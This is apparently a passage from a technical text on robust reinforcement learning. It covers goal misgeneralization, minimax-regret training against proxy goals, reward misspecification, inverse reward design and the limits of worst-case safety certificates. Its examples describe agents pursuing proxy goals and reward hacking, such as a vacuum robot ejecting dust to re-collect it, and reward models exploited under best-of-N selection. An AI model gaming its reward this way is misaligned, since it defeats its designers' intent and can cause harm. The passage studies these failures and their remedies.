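An exact robust planner applies the stated reward in every state. If the state description records the exit's position, this includes states with the exit on the right. The planner may still fail for other reasons, but it has no learned goal that could differ from the stated one.

If heading left and heading for the exit earn the same reward in every training episode, which one a network learns depends on inductive bias. This is the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to pick up some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that offer more frequent feedback. In their key game, for example, an agent picks up a key before every chest it opens.

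These biases are difficult to predict. The maze agent that chose the yellow gem preferred colour to shape, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more. Brown and Young trained 108 agents with PPO to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Twelve agents had a single goal, and the rest learned one goal and then another. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects of a pair in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

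The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that the agents had never had to choose between objects in training. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had held back. They correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of cases. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not share. This suggests that robust fine-tuning may leave an earlier wrong goal partly in place, although Brown and Young studied ordinary training, not robust methods.

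### When a set of kernels leaves the goal undetermined

The most direct objection to relying on uncertainty sets here is that a worst case can reveal a wrong goal only if that goal leads to a low return somewhere in the set. Write $R(\pi,P)$ for the return under the intended reward, as before, and $\tilde R(\pi,P)$ for the return under the proxy. Suppose that, for every kernel in $\mathcal{P}$, any policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended reward. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy that is optimal for the proxy under all these kernels. Then

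$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\tilde\pi,P)\;=\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)$$

The right-hand side is the best worst-case value that any policy can achieve, so the proxy policy achieves it too. Worst-case training therefore does not favor a policy that pursues the intended goal over the proxy policy.

Suppose the robot's uncertainty set includes every fall probability from 0 to 0.40, but the exit is always on the left. A robot that heads left and a robot that heads for the exit take the same steps under every kernel, so they have the same worst-case return. Extending the interval to 0.60 would change both returns by the same amount.

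A better dynamics model can even make the outcome worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one predicting the next state and the other predicting the reward. Improving the next-state model should reduce failures of competence, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Suppose the left-hand door in the new building leads to a laboratory where the robot damages equipment. A robot that falls on 40 per cent of its trips reaches the laboratory on the other 60 per cent. If robust training reduces falls to 5 per cent, the robot reaches the laboratory on 95 per cent of its trips.

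This argument from Ngo and colleagues is conceptual, and it does not imply that robust training is generally harmful. The same improvement helps a robot with the right goal, and if the wrong door leads to an empty cupboard, arriving there more often does little harm. But a lower rate of falls is not enough to establish that a robust agent is safer, so its developers also need to check where it goes when it stays upright.

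### Levels that separate the goals

Some uncertainty sets might still help. A kernel describes everything that can happen after an action, so a set can include buildings with the exit in different places as well as floors with different friction. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study training on this kind of set. They call each fully specified environment a level, written $\theta$, with its own starting conditions and transition kernel. In their main results, the policy observes which level it is in.

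They classify levels by what the proxy goal would lead an agent to do. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi \tilde R(\pi,\theta)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_\pi R(\pi,\theta)$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy earns an intended return more than $C$ below the best possible. A building with the exit on the left is non-distinguishing, because a robot that heads left reaches the exit. If the exit is on the right, the same robot earns no intended return, so training there can correct it.

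Their first theorem concerns average return, the objective in domain randomization, with all returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Since training rarely finds an exact optimum, suppose it can produce any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best intended return there.

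The proof is that a policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. For example, if the exit is on the right in 1 per cent of training buildings and in all deployment buildings, a robot that always heads left loses an average of 0.01 in training and 1 in deployment. The theorem does not model the biases that determine which nearly optimal policy a network learns, so it shows only that training could produce such a policy.

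### Regret and worst-case return

A natural remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. What the adversary tries to achieve makes a large difference. A return-minimizing adversary looks for levels where the agent's return is low, as in a robust MDP. A regret-maximizing adversary looks for levels where the agent does much worse than it could have done. The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

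$$G(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',\theta)-R(\pi,\theta)$$

Suppose the family also contains buildings with a bricked-up exit, where no robot can earn any reward. The table compares three robots. The average assumes that 98 per cent of training buildings have the exit on the left, 1 per cent have it on the right and 1 per cent have it bricked up.

| Robot | Return, exit on left | Return, exit on right | Return, exit bricked up | Average return | Worst-case return | Maximum regret |
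|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the exit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot that heads for the exit and the robot that heads left have nearly the same average return. All three robots have the same worst-case return, because each gets 0 in the bricked-up building. Maximum regret identifies the right robot, because no robot could have done better in the bricked-up building, so that building adds no regret.

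Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Their second theorem is about minimax regret, which aims to make the maximum regret as small as possible. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible maximum regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return on any distribution of levels from the family. Since the policy can see the level, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore on average in deployment. This holds even if the designers do not know what the proxy is. If the adversary falls short of the true maximum regret by up to $\delta$, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon+\delta$.

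The comparison with average return uses the same $\varepsilon$ for both objectives, although it is much harder to achieve for maximum regret. A maximum regret of 0.01 requires near-perfect behaviour in every level, whereas an agent with an average loss of 0.01 can fail completely in 1 per cent of them. The theorem therefore shows what successful minimax-regret training would guarantee, but experiments are needed to find out whether current algorithms can get close.

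For worst-case return, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a negative result, their fourth theorem. Let $f$ be the best return achievable in the least favourable level. For each level, define

$$c(\theta,f)=\min\big\{R(\pi,\theta):\ R(\pi,\theta)\ge f\big\}$$

$c(\theta,f)$ is the lowest return that a policy can get in $\theta$ while staying at or above $f$. Some policy with the best possible worst-case return gets only $c(\theta,f)$ in every level outside those the adversary chooses. If one building has a bricked-up exit, $f$ is 0, and a policy can be optimal for the worst case while getting a return of 0 in every building. Without that building, $f$ would be 1, and maximizing worst-case return would rule out the robot that heads left. The weakness appears when the highest possible return is much lower in some levels than in others.

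This result counts against training a network to maximize a single worst-case number. It does not apply in the same way to robust value iteration, which would still choose the right-hand door when the exit is there, regardless of what happened in the bricked-up building.

Replacing worst-case return with regret also changes how cautious an agent is about physical risks. When the fall probability $q$ could lie anywhere in [0.007, 0.093], the robust planner took the detour, which guaranteed a return of 5. The crossing's regret is at most about 0.6, at the highest $q$, while the detour's can reach 4.6, at the lowest $q$. A planner that must choose one route and minimizes maximum regret therefore crosses, which lowers the guaranteed return to 4.4. Designers who switch to regret to protect the agent's goal may give up some protection against falls.

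The guarantee is also weaker if the agent cannot tell which level it is in, as is usual in a robust MDP, where it does not know which kernel it faces. Suppose some buildings have two closed doors with the exit behind one of them, and the robot can try only one. The best it can do is choose by coin toss, which gives a regret of 0.5 whichever door is right. Since no policy can have a maximum regret below 0.5, minimax regret gives the robot no reason to reduce its regret below 0.5 in other buildings. It may go to the wrong door half the time even where the exit is in plain view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this gap to the bound in their third theorem, and suggest closing the gap with a refinement that then minimizes regret in the remaining levels.

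### Three grid worlds

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of three of the earlier games on a 13-by-13 grid. In the corner maze, the cheese is usually in the top left corner during training. In the dish maze, the training cheese is usually on a dish, and reaching the dish without the cheese ends the episode with no reward. In keys and chests, most training levels have three keys and ten chests, while the test levels have ten keys and three chests.

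They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and tested every agent on levels from the distinguishing generator. All agents learned with PPO, for 200 million steps in the mazes and 400 million in keys and chests. The methods differed in how they chose training levels:

- Domain randomization draws new levels from the fixed training distribution.
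- Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels from the same distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps the highest-regret levels in a buffer of 4,096 and trains on those.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to levels in the buffer, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the new versions if their estimated regret is high.

Domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The agents with the wrong goal had kept their skills, since they did well on ordinary levels and went to the corner or the dish in the test levels. The required share varies widely between games, and Langosco and colleagues needed only 2 per cent in CoinRun. Developers who don't know the proxy cannot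 tell in advance how many distinguishing levels to include.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods avoided the failure when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some avoided it with fewer. They worked by showing the agent rare levels more often. For example, if an adversary raises the share of levels with the exit on the right from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, the average loss from always heading left rises from 0.01 to 0.5, so training is much more likely to correct that behaviour. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, avoided the failure in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

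Longer training with domain randomization was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the dish maze, domain randomization eventually succeeded when 0.1 per cent of training levels were distinguishing levels. At lower shares, it performed worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Regret-based runs took about twice as long in the mazes, because the algorithm also has to play levels to estimate regret, but this increase is small compared with training for 7.5 times as many steps.

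The size of the regret-based methods' advantage in the dish maze depends partly on a bias that the researchers built into the agent's observation. They made the dish conspicuous by repeating its position in six of the observation's nine layers, while the cheese had one. When they gave the dish only one layer, all methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Extra layers made domain randomization much more likely to fail but made little difference to the regret-based methods.

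### What the return-minimizing adversary found

The researchers then replaced regret with low return, so the adversary looked for levels where the agent earned as little as possible. They tried this with PLR and two versions of ACCEL, in the corner maze and in keys and chests. Training collapsed, and the agents did badly on both the test levels and ordinary levels, which agents trained with domain randomization had handled easily.

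In the corner maze, random walls made about 18 per cent of the ordinary training levels unsolvable by cutting the mouse off from the cheese. Under most training distributions, however, unsolvable mazes filled about 80 per cent of the adversary's buffer. The regret-based methods quickly removed these mazes from their buffers because regret is zero when no reward is possible.

These results confirm that unsolvable levels can ruin worst-case training. They are weaker evidence about goals, because the agents became wholly incompetent instead of skilfully pursuing a proxy. A direct demonstration would need a capable agent that trained against a return-minimizing adversary and still learned the wrong goal.

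Designers could use a path-finding program to remove unsolvable mazes, and in the corner maze this would fix the objective. The discount factor is 0.999 and no shortest path takes more than 128 steps, so the best return in any solvable maze is at least $0.999^{127}$, about 0.88. A mouse that ignored the cheese in one solvable maze would get 0 there, so it could not be optimal for the worst case.

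The same filter would not be enough in the keys and chests environment. Some solvable levels there have only one chest within reach, so the best worst-case return is at most 1. An agent could match it by quickly opening one chest in every level and spending the rest of its time collecting keys.

Filtering might not prevent the collapse in training either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that training collapsed mainly because the adversary chose levels where the current agent never received a reward, so the agent had nothing to learn from. A solvable but very difficult maze has the same effect on an agent early in training.

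### What regret-based training needs

The guarantee against a wrong goal depends on assumptions that may fail outside a grid world. The most basic is that the training family contains levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. The main version of ACCEL could copy and alter a level with the cheese away from the corner, but it could not move the cheese itself, so it failed when the training distribution had no such levels. Another version could move the cheese and succeeded even then. Its designers had allowed the cheese's position to change, although they did not have to identify the corner as the proxy. If nobody thinks to let the exit move, no adversary can generate a level that shows the robot is heading for the left-hand door rather than the exit.

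Sometimes people can notice the problem by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a small grid world in which the goal and a patch of lava never moved during training. The policy was a decision tree, a readable list of nested conditions, and those conditions showed that the agent had not learned the general task. Tests confirmed this when the agent got stuck after the goal or lava was moved. This is an imperfect example of a wrong goal, because getting stuck is a loss of competence by Langosco and colleagues' definition. Most policies are also far too large to read this way.

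Regret-based training also needs the reward to be correct in the rare levels that the adversary finds. If the designers' reward is wrong in those levels, the adversary will train the agent more heavily on the mistake.

The algorithm also needs the highest return the agent could have achieved on each level. In the experiments with exact regret, a program found this by solving every level. It computed a shortest path for the mazes and checked 21,600 orders of collection per level for keys and chests. Developers who can solve every training level already have a good solution to the task, at least in simulation. For harder problems, they need to estimate the highest return.

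In the experiments, estimated regret was the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average. This works when the agent sometimes succeeds by luck, but lucky successes are rare in a keys and chests level with ten keys and only three chests. Suppose the best possible return in that level is 3, the agent averages 1, and its highest return so far is 1.5. The estimated regret is 0.5 when the real regret is 2, so the adversary neglects a level that would have corrected the agent.

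With this estimate, the adversary in keys and chests no longer chose distinguishing levels more often than chance. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization, apparently because its greater freedom to alter levels let the poor estimates mislead it further. The problem is likely to arise in other complex tasks too, because an agent with a wrong goal seldom tries the behaviour that would show how much return it is missing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best achievable return, but that network would also have to find the intended behaviour.

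Even an accurate measure of regret may not capture what matters for safety. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) criticizes theoretical work that measures agents against the best possible performance, because falling short of the best can mean anything from a missed benefit to a disaster. Suppose a successful crossing is worth 10 and a fall onto a person scores −5,000. Scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 divides every difference by 5,010. A robot that never moves gives up 10, so its regret is 0.002. A robot that falls onto someone in 1 per cent of crossings and succeeds in the rest has a regret of 0.01, so both robots satisfy a bound of 0.01.

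Marklund and colleagues propose comparing an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Here that baseline is 0, which the idle robot matches, while the other robot averages about −40 per crossing. To measure how bad a harmful outcome is, they add a second reference point, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. They treat performance as more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards that value, because the agent is then undoing more of what people had already achieved. Their criticism applies to a whole style of analysis and is not a test of minimax-regret training, but it implies that designers who use a regret bound should also ask whether the permitted shortfall could include serious harm.

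## Can the uncertainty set cover a misspecified reward?

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. Designers can also write the wrong reward. Exact planning does not correct this error, because the planner optimizes whatever reward it is given.

Suppose the engineers set the reward for a fall at −50, but the correct reward is −500. If the fall probability $q$ lies between 0.02 and 0.08, the robust planner certifies that crossing has a value of at least 5.2 and sends the robot across. Under the correct reward, the value at $q=0.08$ is $10\times0.92-500\times0.08=-30.8$. The real dynamics are inside the set, so the certificate is valid for the reward the engineers specified, but not for the correct one.

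Robustness to dynamics can even cause the bad behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) mentions a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dust, so it ejects dust to collect it again. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the written reward in a way its designers did not want. Suppose honest cleaning should collect 35 grams an hour, but could collect as little as 5 if dust settles slowly, while re-collecting ejected dust always yields at least 28. An ordinary planner cleans the house, but a robust planner compares the worst cases, 5 and 28, and ejects the dust.

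### Planning for the worst reward

The natural extension is to replace the single reward function with a set $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ J(\pi,r)$$

where $J(\pi,r)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$ and a known kernel. If a fall could cost anything from 50 to 500, the crossing has a worst-case value of −15.5 at $q=0.05$, and the robot takes the detour. Planners can also combine the two kinds of set. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, put one ball around the nominal transitions and another around the nominal rewards, and take the worst of both at every step.

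The shape of the reward set matters a great deal. If every reward could be lower by the same amount $\alpha$, every policy would lose $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ and the planner would choose exactly as before. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, instead give the adversary one budget for the whole table of rewards. Their set contains every $r$ with $\lVert r-r_0\rVert_p\le\alpha$, where $r_0$ is the nominal reward. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The worst-case return is then

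$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}J(\pi,r)=J(\pi,r_0)-\alpha\,\lVert d^\pi\rVert_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

Here $q$ is an exponent, not the fall probability. The adversary does the most damage by lowering the rewards that the policy collects most often, so robustness amounts to a penalty on concentrated visits. At $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted visits add up to 10. With $p=2$ and $\alpha=1$, a policy that loops evenly over four state-action pairs loses 5, while one that spreads its visits evenly over 25 pairs loses 2. This penalty would apply to the vacuum cleaner's loop.

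Planning with this set is tractable even though the set is not rectangular. Changing the reward, unlike changing the transition kernel, does not affect how often a given policy visits each state, so the policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards with fixed weights. Gadot and colleagues prove that a policy gradient method converges to the best robust policy for any $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity.

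They first tested the idea on small random problems, drawing 1,000 reward functions whose errors were correlated across states. In the worst 5 per cent of draws, the single-budget policy earned more reward than an $s$-rectangular one and was less sensitive to the choice of radius. They then added the penalty to PPO on two simulated control tasks, driving a car up a hill and walking on four legs. Each task reduced the reward within a certain range of actions or positions, and the tests changed that range. When the range moved far from its training value, the robust agents outperformed both ordinary PPO and domain randomization, even though domain randomization had trained on varied ranges. The robust agents also did better under the unchanged reward, so some of the gain may be a general benefit of regularization.

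This set is weak for safety because it contains no information about where the designers are likely to be wrong. A single step onto dangerous ground hardly affects the visit penalty, and spreading visits more evenly can take a robot into more unfamiliar places.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design (IRD) uses the context in which the designer wrote the reward to infer which parts of it to doubt. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. She writes a reward that works on her training map, which has no lava, but the deployed robot encounters lava.

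Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat her reward as an observation about what she wants. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\big)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ is the list of features of a path $\xi$, such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses, and $w^*$ is the list of true weights on those features. The average is over the paths the robot would take in training if it optimized the written weights $\tilde w$. A larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

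Suppose Alice's reward is −1 for each dirt cell, −3 for each grass cell and 0 for each lava cell. In deployment, the direct path has four dirt cells and two lava cells, which totals −4, and the detour has nine dirt cells, which totals −9. A robot that takes her reward literally drives through the lava. Under inverse reward design, lava weights of +50, 0 and −50 stay as probable as before, because all three lead to the same behaviour on a training map without lava. If they are equally likely, their average is 0, so a planner that maximizes expected reward still drives through the lava. A worst-case planner uses the −50 weight, scores the direct path at $-4-100=-104$ and takes the detour.

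In simulated grids where 5 per cent of the test map was lava, IRD agents entered lava less often than agents that optimized the written reward. This held both when the robot had a sensor for each terrain and when it had only 50 raw measurements per cell and nobody had defined a feature for lava. IRD also helped with a form of reward hacking where two sensors agreed in training but one registered lava as the target in the test. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. Agents that optimized the written reward did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. IRD did worse because it had to infer the reward from behaviour planned on those labels, which are not a linear function of the raw measurements.

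Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could have their planner choose one worst reward for the whole path or a separate one at each step, a choice that bears on rectangularity. Choosing separately is more cautious, and it avoided lava more reliably in their trials. They suspect it did better because they used a limited sample of rewards. Separate choices require only that each bad terrain be penalized by at least one sampled reward, while a single choice requires one sampled reward that penalizes them all. Gadot and colleagues instead found an advantage for a single budget, but they had an exact formula for the worst reward and did not need to sample.

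### Is the true reward in the set?

As with kernels, the guarantee holds only if the uncertainty set covers the true reward, but coverage is harder to check for rewards. We can tell from the records if the robot falls more often than the model predicts, but someone who knows how much damage a fall does must review them to determine that the penalty should have been 500.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that IRD cannot be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. For instance, if the robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values expresses what Alice wants. In a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the only requirement on the space of possible true rewards is that Bayesian inference over it is feasible, which does not ensure that it contains the true reward.

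IRD also depends on the designer having been right about the training environment. In the earlier example, the engineers set the reward for a fall at −50 instead of −500. If they could have written either a reward that sends the robot across or one that sends it round, then at $q=0.05$ and $\beta=1$, engineers whose true penalty is 50 would choose the first with probability 0.88. Engineers whose true penalty is 500 would almost never choose it, so when they do so by mistake, IRD treats the choice as evidence, by a factor of about 700 million, that the penalty is 50 rather than 500. IRD can therefore strengthen an error about something the designer considered, even though it protects against things the designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

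### The choice of baseline

A designer could try to guarantee coverage by including almost every reward, but a worst-case planner also needs a baseline, an option whose value it sets to 0 under every candidate reward. It needs one because a reward function expresses only relative preferences. Adding 100 to the value of every option under one candidate doesn't change how the options rank under that candidate, but it can change which option has the best worst case.

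Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel across a garden. It can wait, follow the path or take a shortcut over unfamiliar ground. Three rewards are possible: the one its designers wrote, one that treats the unfamiliar ground as dangerous, and one under which the robot should stay out of the garden. The last three columns show each action's worst value relative to a baseline.

| Action | As written | Ground is dangerous | Garden is off limits | Worst, relative to waiting | Worst, relative to path | Worst, relative to shortcut |
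|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | −5 | −8 |
| Path | 5 | 5 | −4 | −4 | **0** | −3 |
| Shortcut | 8 | −20 | −6 | −20 | −25 | **0** |

The agent picks whichever action serves as the baseline, because that action's relative value is always 0 and every other action has a negative relative value under at least one candidate reward. The set is so wide that the rewards no longer influence the decision, so the engineer effectively chooses the action by choosing the baseline.

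More information about the reward helps. If the owner confirms that the robot may enter the garden, the third candidate is ruled out, and the robot chooses the path whether the baseline is waiting or the path itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer such questions will be essential, partly because a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones, such as lava.

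They compared three baselines. With the initial state as the baseline, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. With the average features of the training runs, it tries to reproduce what it did in training. The third baseline is a smoothed version of the best total reward available under each candidate reward, which resembles minimizing regret. The training baseline worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists worst-case planning and comparison with a baseline as alternatives, but a worst-case planner without an explicit baseline uses whatever the designers happened to encode as 0 as its baseline.

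Regret compares each action with the best one under each candidate reward, but the result still depends on how the candidates are scaled, and they have no common unit. In the garden, the largest regret is 8 for waiting, 4 for the path and 25 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the path. Multiplying the written reward by ten doesn't change how it ranks the actions, but the largest regrets become 80, 30 and 25, so the robot takes the shortcut.

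### Pessimism about learned rewards

Many developers now train a network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an agent's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a good fit to the ratings is not enough. The ratings cover one distribution of behaviour, but optimizing the agent against the model's predictions shifts its behaviour to another distribution, where those predictions may be wrong.

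Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build a reward set for this situation. It contains every reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the written or learned one over the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits. They scale all rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy, which fixes both the baseline and the unit. If the true reward is in the set and the new policy $\pi$ does only things that the reference policy sometimes does, its average true reward per step exceeds the reference policy's by at least

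$$\rho\,m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

where $m$ is the new policy's average written reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how far its visits depart from the reference policy's. Take $m=1$ and $\chi^2=2$. At $\rho=0.9$ the guaranteed improvement is 0.46. At $\rho=0.4$ it is −0.52, so keeping the reference policy is the better guarantee.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering grid and language-model training. The method had better worst-case returns than ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy but relies on a single reward. This result is weak evidence because the method optimizes the worst case directly and the evaluation left out runs that went where the reference policy never goes. Liu and colleagues claim only that the method was competitive on the true reward.

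A more informative test scored the finished policies in the traffic and pandemic tasks on 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several correlations. The general method had the highest average score and lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. A variant that assumed a known list of features lost much of its advantage when the true reward used features missing from the list, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions. There is also no established way to choose $\rho$.

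In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) test pessimism under a clearer shift. A language model writes $N$ answers to a question, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As $N$ grows, the reward model increasingly picks odd answers that it overrates. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They treat a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unusual, and subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's score. This lowers doubtful scores but does not compute a minimum over a stated uncertainty set, so it has no coverage guarantee.

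They then applied the same penalty to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a broader set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$, then at $N=512$.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
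| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Pessimism reduced the exploitation of reward errors in all three cases, and reduced it most where the reward model was worst. But on the two shifted sets, the best rule ignored the reward model's score and picked the most typical answer. This is the baseline problem again, because the default determines the choice when the reward is unreliable enough. Part of the benefit may come from format, since typical answers more often followed the required layout. Typical answers can also be bad, and on MATH-500, selecting by the penalty alone gave a wrong answer 88 per cent of the time at $N=512$.

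## Do worst-case guarantees create false confidence?

A robust certificate is one number with a proof behind it, so people can easily take it as proof that the agent is safe. Suppose again that engineers record 500 falls in 10,000 simulated crossings. The fall probability $q$ then lies between 0.036 and 0.064, and the planner certifies the crossing at about 6.2. Someone who relies on that number also assumes the following:

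- The real fall probability lies inside the interval.
- The state description leaves out nothing that could push the probability beyond the interval, such as ice.
- The reward of −50 for a fall reflects the harm that a fall does.
- The average over many crossings matters, not the outcome of any single one.
- The algorithm found the true minimum over the interval, and the theorem behind it is correct.

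Better data can improve the interval, better sensors can improve the state description, and better reward design can improve the reward. But even if all three are right, a good average result can still include serious harm, and an algorithm can fail to do what its designers claim.

### A good return can include many falls

At the upper end of the interval, the robot falls in 6.4 per cent of crossings. Over 50 independent crossings, the probability of at least one fall is

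$$1-(1-0.064)^{50}\approx 0.96$$

and the robot falls about three times on average. It still earns about 309 in total, as certified, because five successful crossings make up for one fall under the stated reward.

To keep the chance of any fall in 50 crossings below 5 per cent, $q$ must be at most about 0.1 per cent. The engineers would need about 2,900 crossings on the real floor without a fall to establish this with 95 per cent confidence.

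A larger penalty makes the planner more cautious. With a reward of −500 for a fall, the worst-case value of the crossing drops to about −22 and the robot takes the detour. But with any finite penalty, the rewards from enough successful crossings still outweigh the penalty for a fall. A high success rate can likewise hide violations of safety limits, as in the drawer-opening test.

Engineers can avoid this trade-off by computing the worst-case probability of reaching a bad state. They give "fallen" a value of 1 and every safe final state a value of 0, then replace the robust Bellman update with

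$$u(s)=\min_a\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,u(s')$$

$u(s)$ is the lowest probability of ever falling that the agent can guarantee from state $s$. The formula leaves out rewards, so they cannot offset a fall. For a robot that must make 50 crossings, the formula gives a probability of 0.96.

### Giving safety its own budget

A planner that only minimizes harm may decide to do nothing. A robust constrained MDP instead maximizes the worst-case return within a robust cost budget:

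$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}C(\pi,P)\le d$$

where $C(\pi,P)$ is the expected cost. With the earlier budget of $d=0.06$ and a cost of 1 for a fall, the crossing breaks the constraint because its worst-case cost is 0.064. The robot takes the detour, although the crossing has the higher certified return.

The budget still limits an average cost. An expected cost of 0.06 could come from a 6 per cent chance of a cost of 1 or a 0.06 per cent chance of a cost of 100. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) uses constraints of this kind as a compromise between safety and performance, and contrasts them with shielding, which blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs.

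Combining constraints with an uncertainty set also makes planning harder. Researchers often solve an ordinary constrained MDP by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and maximizing the result. The result is itself a reward, so dynamic programming still works. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2024) shows that this approach generally fails with an uncertainty set, because the reward and the cost can have different worst-case transition kernels.

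Suppose a robot has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of getting into a room, and otherwise its trip ends with no reward or cost. In the room it can work carefully, for a reward of 10 and no cost, or fast, for a reward of 21 and a cost of 10. If each unit of cost cancels one unit of reward, and there is no discounting, then once the robot is in the room, fast work is worth 11 and careful work is worth 10. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end, so it chooses fast work.

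Before the robot enters, the order reverses. Careful work guarantees $0.4\times10=4$, but fast work guarantees only $0.4\times21-0.6\times10=2.4$. The second figure uses 0.4 for the reward and 0.6 for the cost because the reward is lowest when the robot seldom gets in and the cost is highest when it often does. The best choice inside the room therefore depends on how the robot got there, which a state-by-state calculation does not account for.

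Zhang and colleagues prove that no update rule can both choose the best action state by state and converge to the correct combined value for every policy and price. This rules out a popular class of algorithms, but not every method.

They also found an exception. Their constraints require the agent to collect at least a certain amount of something, and a contamination set lets the adversary send the agent to a failure state where it collects nothing more. That state is the worst outcome for both the reward and the constraints, so the conflict disappears. The solution is then ordinary planning with a smaller discount factor, as with the contamination sets described earlier.

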